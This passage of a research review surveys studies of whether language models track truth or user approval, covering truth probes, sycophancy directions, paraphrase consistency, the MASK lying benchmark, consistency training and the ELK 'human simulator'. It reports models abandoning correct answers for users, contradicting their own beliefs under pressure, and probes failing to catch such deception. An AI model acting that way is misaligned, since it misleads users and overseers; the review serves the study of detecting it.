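The ordinary statements came in five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Paris is the capital of France"), logical ("99 < 100"), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical (whether a described action is wrong). Some false versions contained "not" and others changed a number or a name, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting negation. Ying and colleagues presented each statement as the assistant's reply, averaged the activations over the reply's tokens, and trained linear probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

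To collect sycophantic answers, the researchers asked the model science and maths questions from MMLU, then asked again with the user first giving a biography, such as that of a physics professor at Stanford, and naming an answer. If the model dropped its first answer for the user's, the new answer counted as a lie. The honest counterpart had the same biography and question, but the user named the model's first answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting agreement.

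A "lie" in this set is an answer that differs from the model's first answer, which may itself have been wrong. Ying and colleagues got much the same results when they kept only the questions the model first answered correctly.

In another set, the user expects falsehoods. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and true or false statements follow. This set reverses the labels, so true statements count as lies because they go against what the user asked for.

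### Where the probes fail

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| Ordinary truths | Sycophantic answers, or statements with reversed labels | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic answers | Definitional truths | 0.60 |
| Statements with reversed labels | Ordinary truths | about 0.28 |

The AUROC for sycophantic answers should have been close to 1 if the truth direction tracked truth, and about 0.5 if it tracked what the user will accept, because the user accepts both the honest and the sycophantic answers. The observed value is much closer to 0.5.

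This alone does not show that the direction tracks acceptance. Many of the MMLU questions take several steps to solve, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes do worse on such statements even when no user is involved. The model may also have come to represent the user's answer as true, in which case a working truth probe would score the two replies similarly.

Results on the set with reversed labels fit neither simple hypothesis. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0 on it, and a probe for what the user expects should score close to 1. When a probe was trained on this set and tested on ordinary statements, it ranked false statements above true ones in about 72% of pairs, so it had learned something that overlaps with literal truth. The instruction to play a role may itself change how a model represents facts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically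 over a conversation* (2026) reports that a Gemma model's representations of factuality could change greatly when researchers replayed role-play conversations to it, while those for generic questions stayed roughly the same.

A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best single-set probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one set usually fails to find it. But this probe doesn't detect literal truth, because its training labels marked false statements as honest whenever the user had asked for falsehoods. It also needed labelled examples of sycophancy to detect sycophancy. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

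### Geometry, erasure and steering

The usual way to compare two probe directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It predicted only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between sets. Ying and colleagues did much better, at 98%, with a version that takes into account how much the activations vary:

similarity of a and b = a · Σb / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)]

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the activations in the test set. Suppose there are only two activations, with variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation between them. One probe has weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes nearly oppose each other. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the activation on which they disagree varies much less than the other.

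The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. Its success is less surprising for that reason, because if a set's own probe is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well on that set. The result is still a useful warning that a small ordinary cosine does not establish that a model represents two kinds of truth separately.

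Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that generalize to different degrees by erasing them one at a time. They trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and so on. The first direction was at least 85% accurate on every set. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked on a single set and did little better than chance on the rest. Their "spectrum" hypothesis is that a model has very general truth directions, very specific ones, and many in between. That would explain why some researchers find one truth direction and others find several.

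To test whether a model uses these directions, the researchers changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along several of them. They then measured, on 1,024 factual questions, the model's odds of giving the correct answer rather than a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one set raised these odds by about 5% on average. The most general direction lowered them by about 7%, mainly because it made the wrong answers more probable. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered them even more.

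The questions were purely factual, which put a direction partly derived from sycophantic answers at a disadvantage. Even so, the result weakens the case for calling the general direction the model's belief, if a belief has to guide what the model does. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific directions, useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

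### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of ordinary truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic answers in both base and chat models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The base models' results were still weak, but they were better than the chat models' results on the same kind of test, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the failure in chat models.

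The gap also appeared in a smaller Llama model. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The gap may therefore depend partly on how the probe is trained.

Ying and colleagues propose that post-training moves a model's representations of sycophantic answers away from those of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Preference tuning can make sycophancy more common if the reward favours agreement with false beliefs. But their comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. They also did not test whether moving the representations back would make a chat model less sycophantic.

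Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared truth directions in the base, supervised-only and fully post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Like Marks and Tegmark, they found each direction by taking a difference of averages, here after a prompt with four worked examples. The directions were highly similar at all stages.

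A probe trained on the base model's activations also worked on those of the Llama chat model. Each probe in the table was trained on the five sets of statements it wasn't tested on.

| Statements | Accuracy of the assistant's own probe | Accuracy of the base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
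| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's truth direction was also about as effective as the assistant's own at switching the assistant's verdicts between "true" and "false". The same methods did detect a change in refusal. The assistant refused 98% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's cut it only to 95%.

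The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Du and colleagues used simple statements with no user opinion and tested whether post-training moved the direction for ordinary facts. Ying and colleagues tested how that direction relates to the one for sycophantic answers. Suppose the factual direction is identical in both models, but the sycophancy direction is 45 degrees from it in the base model and 80 degrees from it in the chat model. Du and colleagues would find no change, while Ying and colleagues would find that the cosine between the two directions fell from 0.71 to 0.17. On this reading, post-training leaves the representation of plain facts mostly unchanged and changes what happens when a user gives an opinion.

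Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons" explain the change in confidence that follows post-training. These neurons act on a model's probabilities much like a temperature. They were largely the same before and after post-training, so they can't account for the change.

### Agreement, praise and giving way

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true one, and flattery of the user. It used sums and simple facts that the models reliably got right when no user expressed a view. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two types of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07, although it rose somewhat in later layers. Flattery had its own direction throughout. These results suggest that one probe and one correction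 may not be enough to deal with sycophancy.

The directions also had separate effects on the model's behaviour. Steering the model's activations along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 17 percentage points on average, and the rates of the other two behaviours by about one point at most. The effects were smaller on TruthfulQA questions, where steering moved agreement with misinformation from 50% to between 45% and 53%.

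So the model has more than a single overactive tendency to agree. But when a reply that agrees with the user is false, the user's claim is false too. A direction that separates false agreement from true agreement could therefore represent sycophancy, the falsehood of the reply, or the falsehood of the user's claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

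*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In half of the conversations, the model corrected a false claim and then either gave way or held firm when the user pushed back. In the other half, the user pressed an opinion on a question where the model had been neutral, so giving way involved no factual error. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on one half and tested on each half.

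| Model | Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on factual sycophancy worked almost as well on sycophancy where there was no fact to get wrong, so it must largely detect deference to the user rather than falsehood. In Llama, the two kinds of sycophancy had much less in common, so something tied to factual error may play a larger part. Baez and colleagues caution, however, that other differences between the datasets may remain.

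Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, sets out the general problem. In a game where a model should tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals, "the true answer" and "the answer the game requires" are always the same label in conversations with allies. A probe trained only on those conversations may follow either, and testing its accuracy on more of them can't show which. The experimenter has to add examples where the two labels differ.

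Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They trained probes to distinguish cases where a model abandoned a correct answer after the user expressed doubt from cases where it kept the answer. One probe for Gemma 3 4B reached 99.6% accuracy. But every change of answer in these data was from right to wrong, so the probe might have detected any change of answer, or the apology that came with it. The model also changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 11% of cases, and testing the probe on those would have helped to show which of these it detected.

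Probe accuracy also poorly predicted which directions affected the model. Probes on Gemma's feed-forward layers were up to 97.3% accurate, but steering with them lowered the model's answer accuracy after a challenge, from 42.6% to 39.6%. Steering a few attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, raised answer accuracy to 53.6%. Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and truth directions from earlier work, which fits the poor transfer that Ying and colleagues saw.

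In the sycophancy set of Ying and colleagues, the model agreed with the user every time, so a probe could not separate lies from honest answers by detecting agreement. But the model "lied" whenever the user named an answer other than its first choice, and was honest whenever the user named its first choice. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting a conflict between the user's opinion and the model's own answer, whatever the model went on to say. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to include cases in which the user named a wrong answer and the model rejected it.

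### Deferring to an expert

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a user's opinion can be evidence, and that a rational system should take it into account. So it isn't obvious that a model should stand by its answer when a physics professor disagrees.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the user favours the second. If users pick the right option 85% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, Bayes' rule multiplies the second probability by 0.85 and the others by 0.05, then rescales them to add up to 100%. The second option rises to 81%, so the model should switch to it. If users pick the right option only 40% of the time and each wrong one 20%, the second option rises to 33% but the first is still ahead at 50%, so switching would be sycophantic.

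Some of what Ying and colleagues observed looks like reasonable updating. Llama 70B adopted the user's answer only 8.5% of the time, and less often when its confidence in its own answer was high. But the credentials deserved limited weight, because the study used the same four biographies for 25 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology.

Other evidence suggests that newer models do weigh their sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added support for a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's belief. The more accurate a source was said to have been, the more often they followed it. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models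 that changed their answers chose the source's more often than the user's.

Models that resisted suggestions from users also resisted good evidence. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and 27% of those from trustworthy sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues also zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two smaller open models. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer useful corrections from reliable sources. A model may therefore score low on sycophancy only because it resists suggestions in general, including correct ones.

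The researchers also tried hiding the answer from the user, telling the model that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistake still misled the model about as often, which counts against the idea that models adjust their answers to whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence that approval played no part in forming the tendency to agree, because preference tuning could produce a tendency that persists with any audience. In both conditions, the researchers had also told the model that its score depended only on being correct.

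Reasonable deference explains the behaviour of smaller models less well. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues prefaced MMLU questions with a user's wrong answer. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters agreed with it 64% of the time on average. The rate changed by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model when the user claimed to be an expert instead of a beginner, although an expert's opinion should count for more. Models agreed more often when the wrong answer was introduced with "I believe" than with "They believe". The seven included OPT, Falcon and Pythia base models, so a model can defer to a user's opinion without any preference tuning.

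Atwell and colleagues use a similar contrast to define sycophancy. They compare how far a model's stated probability moves when the user holds an opinion with how far it moves when a third party holds the same opinion, and count only the extra movement for the user as sycophantic. They found robust evidence of this extra movement across several models and three kinds of uncertain judgement. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Models thus seem to give users' opinions more weight than the evidence justifies.

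A model can also change its estimate for a bad reason, in which case its final answer is neither a lie nor a sensible update. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four models that reason step by step before answering, using science questions that they could usually answer correctly without pressure. The models' sycophancy built up during the reasoning instead of being settled by the prompt. In one case, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed a grandmother's village, then suggested a wrong answer. The model at first favoured the correct answer by odds of about 220 to 1. After a sentence of reasoning that referred to the village, it favoured the user's answer by about 11 to 1.

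The village was not evidence about the question, so the change was a mistake, but by then the model's own probabilities favoured the false answer. That answer would count as a lie under Ying and colleagues' method because it differs from the one the model gives without pressure. A probe that tracked the model's current estimate would not flag it as false.

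## Consistency of answers under paraphrase

To test consistency, researchers ask a model the same question in several wordings and check whether its answer stays the same. The test uses only the model's answers, so they can run it on models whose activations they can't see. Rewording a question doesn't change the facts, so a model whose answer depends on the wording can't be following the facts alone. It is much less clear that a model whose answer stays the same must be following them. Contrast-consistent search applied the idea of checking consistency to statements and their negations.

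*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) is an early test of whether models fill in a missing word the same way when a sentence is paraphrased. It used 328 paraphrases covering 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. All the models did poorly. The large version of BERT, a widely used model at the time, gave the same answer to both paraphrases in only about 61% of pairs. These models had no preference tuning, so training for human approval can't have caused their inconsistency.

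### Llama 2 before and after tuning

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how much the answers of Llama 2 7B and its chat version depend on wording. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real web searches. For each question they collected 12 answers, spread over up to six paraphrases, and turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The variance of these numbers has two parts:

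total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance between paraphrases

Their measure of prompt sensitivity is the share that lies between paraphrases:

ρ = (variance between paraphrases + ε) / (total variance + 2ε)

Here ε is 0.0001, which keeps the ratio defined when all the answers are the same. Suppose a model gives two answers when asked who succeeded Arthur Balfour as prime minister. None of the variance is between paraphrases if the model splits evenly between the answers under every wording, but all of it is if one wording always produces the first answer and another always produces the second.

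Even a model that ignored wording would score above zero, because averages of a few answers differ by chance. Cox and colleagues put this model's expected score at about 1 divided by the number of answers per paraphrase.

| Paraphrases × answers to each | Baseline | TriviaQA: base | Chat | Natural Questions: base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
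| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The chat model was more sensitive in every comparison, but ε may exaggerate the difference. When all 12 answers are the same, both variances are zero and the formula gives 50%, even though the model has shown no sensitivity. If the reported figures are averages over questions, a model that ignored wording and gave 12 identical answers to half the questions would score about 33% in the first row, close to the base model's 34.0% on TriviaQA. A chat model that repeats itself more often would score higher. In the last row the baseline is also 50%, so this problem largely disappears, and the gap between the models shrinks to 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points.

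Better evidence comes from using the total variance to predict which answers are wrong. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but they measure it with AUROC, which reflects only how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. With 12 answers to a single wording, the chat model's AUROC was 0.792 on TriviaQA and 0.681 on Natural Questions. Spreading the 12 answers over six wordings raised these scores to 0.836 and 0.731. The base model's AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.875 to 0.881 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.779 on Natural Questions.

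Prompt sensitivity can distort a confidence estimate. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time under one wording and a different answer 95% of the time under another, an experimenter who uses only one wording will measure 95% confidence. Averaging over both wordings would give about 50% for each answer. For GPT-3.5, six answers to six wordings of a TriviaQA question gave a higher AUROC than 12 answers to one wording (0.849 versus 0.835).

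The chat model's measured sensitivity to wording may be greater only because tuning exaggerated its confidence, and not because it understands questions less well. Suppose a base model gives an answer 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. About 4% of the variance then lies between the wordings. If tuning sharpened the model's probabilities by the amount that a temperature of 2.5 would undo, as in Anthropic's RLHF models, the figures would become 73% and 27%, and the share between wordings would rise to 22%. Rewarding correctness and rewarding approval can both exaggerate confidence in this way. The comparison also covers all of Llama 2's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

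### Consistency as a guide to correctness

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, keep the question's wording the same and change the text before it. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before a word problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The sentence fits the topic but has no bearing on the answer. They sample 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, and define cross-contextual consistency (C3) as 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

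They compared C3 with agreement between answers to paraphrased questions, averaging over 16 models. A higher AUROC and a lower ECE are better.

| Test | AUROC: paraphrasing | C3 | ECE: paraphrasing | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.271 | 0.189 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.072 |
| MMLU high school statistics | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.406 | 0.338 |
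| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.249 | 0.160 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.773 | 0.823 | 0.411 | 0.166 |

C3 did better on every test. Paraphrasing had a lower AUROC than repeating the same question, which conflicts with the results of Cox and colleagues. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model asked to paraphrase a question sometimes changes its meaning. The two studies also score agreement differently, which may partly explain the conflict.

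These scores show that stable answers are more often right, at least on questions like those in the tests. But Wu and colleagues also found questions that the models answered consistently but usually wrongly. They label these questions "biased" and suggest that shared misconceptions may explain them. The statistics questions included a sizeable group of these, which fits C3's AUROC of only 0.597 there. Such questions matter most for telling truth from approval, and consistency is a misleading sign of truth on them.

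Other kinds of consistency may be only weakly related to calibration. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models' behaviour matched their own probabilities. In one experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then bet on them at market odds. Even the most consistent model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate no more than 79% of the time. Another experiment tested whether the models, when a user challenged their answers, defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones, as a consistent model would.

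| Type of consistency | Rank correlation with calibration |
|---|---|
| Betting in line with its own estimates | −0.46 to 0.25 |
| Defending confident answers more often | 0.16 or 0.45, depending on the confidence measure |
| Updating a diagnosis by Bayes' rule | 0.96 |

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the betting results are compatible with no relationship. They still give no reason to expect a well-calibrated model to act on its estimates.

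### Consistency as a condition for belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use consistency to decide whether a model has a belief it could lie about. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about it three times neutrally and, if the answer is yes or no, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count anything the model says about the proposition as a lie.

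Models trained with more computing power passed this check more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for attributing beliefs to them. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of consistency, whether a model's beliefs stay the same as the context grows longer, and found that size alone did not improve it. They designed their questions so that any option the model chose would be correct, which keeps its ability to solve the task from affecting the result.

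MASK counts a model as lying if it contradicts its own consistent answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and it scores accuracy separately. The consistency check therefore doesn't need to establish that the belief is true. It would be inadequate only if used to show that the model tracks truth.

### Truth probes on altered statements

A model's internal representation of truth may also depend on how a statement is written. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a poor result couldn't be due to a probe failing to transfer from normal text.

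On simple statements in their original wording, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as changes to the statements made them less like ordinary text, measured by their improbability under the model. It fell faster for P(True), which uses the model's own output about whether a statement is true, than for the probes. Separation of true from false statements worsened at about the same rate on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Translation reduced separation more than the improbability of the translated text would predict.

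The nonlinear probes performed no worse on negated statements once the researchers had trained them on such statements. This suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation came from how the probes generalised rather than from a lack of information in the model.

Haller and colleagues acknowledge that none of these alterations is a natural paraphrase. A model may fail to interpret a sentence full of typos, and then it can't evaluate the claim by any standard. The results are still evidence against a representation of truth that is independent of wording. But they aren't evidence that the model tracks approval rather than truth, because predicting whether people would accept a claim also requires interpreting it.

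### Two models that pass every paraphrase test

A model could answer consistently by always giving the most popular answer, even when that answer is wrong. If most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, this model answers "Sydney" however the question is worded. None of its variance lies between paraphrases, its C3 is 1, and it passes the MASK belief check.

A second model agrees with any opinion the user gives and otherwise answers correctly. It passes the same tests because the neutral questions contain no opinion. It would also pass if the user stated an opinion, as long as every paraphrase kept it. For example, it would answer "Sydney" to "I think it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" and to any rewording that keeps the user's opinion.

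An ideal truth-tracker passes too, so a pass is equally likely under all three hypotheses and can't distinguish them. In practice the test might even favour popular errors. People have written popular claims in many wordings, so a model could well be more consistent about a common misconception than about an obscure fact. Failing is more informative, since it suggests the model responds to something besides the meaning of the question, but it doesn't show whether a model that did follow the meaning would follow truth or opinion.

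To distinguish the models, an experimenter has to change something that matters to approval and not to truth. The user's opinion is one such thing:

| Question about Australia's capital | Truth-tracker | Popular-answer model | Agreeing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Neutral, reworded | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| User believes it is Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
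| User believes it is Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |

Only the last row exposes the agreeing model. The popular-answer model never changes its answer, so no consistency test can expose it. Detecting the popular-answer model requires a question whose true answer is known independently of what most people think.

### Changing who asks and what they want

MASK includes this kind of change. Each example pairs neutral questions with a prompt that keeps the facts the same but gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for material that would serve someone's interests. Under this prompt, ten models released up to early 2025 contradicted their own consistent answers to the neutral questions on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples.

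The sycophancy data of Ying and colleagues also kept each question fixed while changing the user's opinion. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, went further by varying who makes a claim and comparing models before and after post-training. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on four multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they measured how far a claim moves the model towards the option it names:

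gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(named option)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

Suppose a model gives 60% to A and 10% to B, a gap of 1.79 in log probability. After a user suggests B, the probabilities become 40% and 30%, a gap of 0.29. The suggestion has narrowed the gap by 1.50, but the model still answers A. If post-training had changed the original probabilities to 95% and 1%, the suggestion would have to narrow the gap by about 4.55 to change the answer. A tuned model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second two to twenty times as large.

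A professor's claim already moved every base model more than a claim from a stranger said to be nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons of sources on every dataset, the same source had the larger effect on both the released model and its base model in 196 of 200 cases. Preference tuning can't have created this ranking of sources, and a model that tracks truth should trust experts more. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, which means that much of the claim's effect wasn't a response to evidence.

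Base and tuned models differed much more when the user objected to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no reason and no alternative. On MMLU, the three base models that could do this test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

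Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. When the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, tuned models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the user suggested it after the model had answered, the models followed it on 61% to 100%. Several models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, by contrast, nearly always gave up its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

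Giving way to the bare objection is better evidence of approval-tracking than any difference under paraphrase, but it doesn't show that preference tuning is the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised tuning gave way most often, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, so they might behave differently in an ordinary conversation.

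### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train a model to ignore irrelevant opinions that change its answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to a question containing a user's wrong suggestion as it gave to the question alone. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to have more similar activations for the two prompts. Neither method requires knowing the correct answer.

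Both methods made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic, meaning that they followed users' wrong suggestions less often. BCT did so without lowering MMLU accuracy, which rose slightly in the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested BCT, ACT and two related methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took questions that the models got wrong on their own and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. After training, the correct suggestions had lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. The models had mostly learned to give suggestions less weight and had not learned to tell which were right, so rejecting a wrong suggestion does not by itself show that a model tracks truth.

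The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared. All the training examples put it before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. The attention heads that carried suggestions to the answer before training still accounted for most of the remaining errors. Resetting them corrected 60% to 91% of these errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

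Consistency training can make sycophancy worse if the model's answers to plain prompts are already sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started with models they had deliberately made sycophantic. ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average, but the effect varied in direction between runs and was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to their own starting models, whose answers to plain prompts often contained the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

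The constructed models show the same limit. Successful BCT would make the agreeing model give its neutral answer to everyone. In the example, that answer is Canberra, so the training would help. If the model's neutral answer were a popular error, the training would make it repeat that error even to users who knew the correct answer. The popular-answer model would not change, because it is already perfectly consistent.

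Training for consistency also makes the test less informative. Suppose that, before training, a model that tracks truth would keep its answer against a user's wrong opinion 90% of the time, and one that tracks approval would keep it 20% of the time. Keeping the answer is then 4.5 times more likely if the model tracks truth. If training raises both figures to 95%, keeping the answer is no evidence either way. An experimenter would have to test changes the training did not cover, such as suggestions in new positions in the prompt, and include correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

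## Tests built to separate truth from a judge's opinion

A question that most people get wrong will expose a model that always gives the popular answer. It is much harder to expose a model that predicts what a careful, well-informed judge would conclude, because such a judge is usually right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) centred a research problem on this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and later researchers have built models and tests to study it.

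### A model that predicts its judge

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People want to know what happens in the vault itself, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal computations. They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer.

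Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's own estimate of what happened into terms people use. For example, if the predictor estimates what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

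The two reporters give the same answers wherever the person would be right, so they have the same training loss when every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

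The human simulator can also pass tests of calibration, probing and consistency wherever the judge is reliable. It is calibrated if the judge is. A probe for what the judge would accept fits correct labels as well as a probe for truth does. The simulator's answers are consistent because the judge reaches the same conclusion however the question is worded.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt to detect the human simulator. When a video doesn't show what really happened, the direct translator's answers still vary with the predictor's internal state, so one could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a human simulator can use that internal state as a source of random numbers. If the judge would be 80% sure that the diamond is there, the simulator can answer yes for 80% of internal states and no for the rest, whether or not the diamond is there.

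Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. Their argument therefore doesn't show that human simulators are likely. To find out what an existing model does, an experimenter needs questions on which the judge is wrong and the true answer is known.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

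In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models whose answers are wrong in a known way. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it named Bob. On addition questions, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 52. On geography questions, he puts a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which is right for Paris but wrong for Cape Town and New York.

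The researchers trained linear probes on prompts that named Alice. There, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. They then applied the probes to prompts that named Bob, where the two often differ. In the hardest version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success as

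share of gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53 on the hard questions. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

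| Probe | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, comparing activations for both possible answers | 75% |
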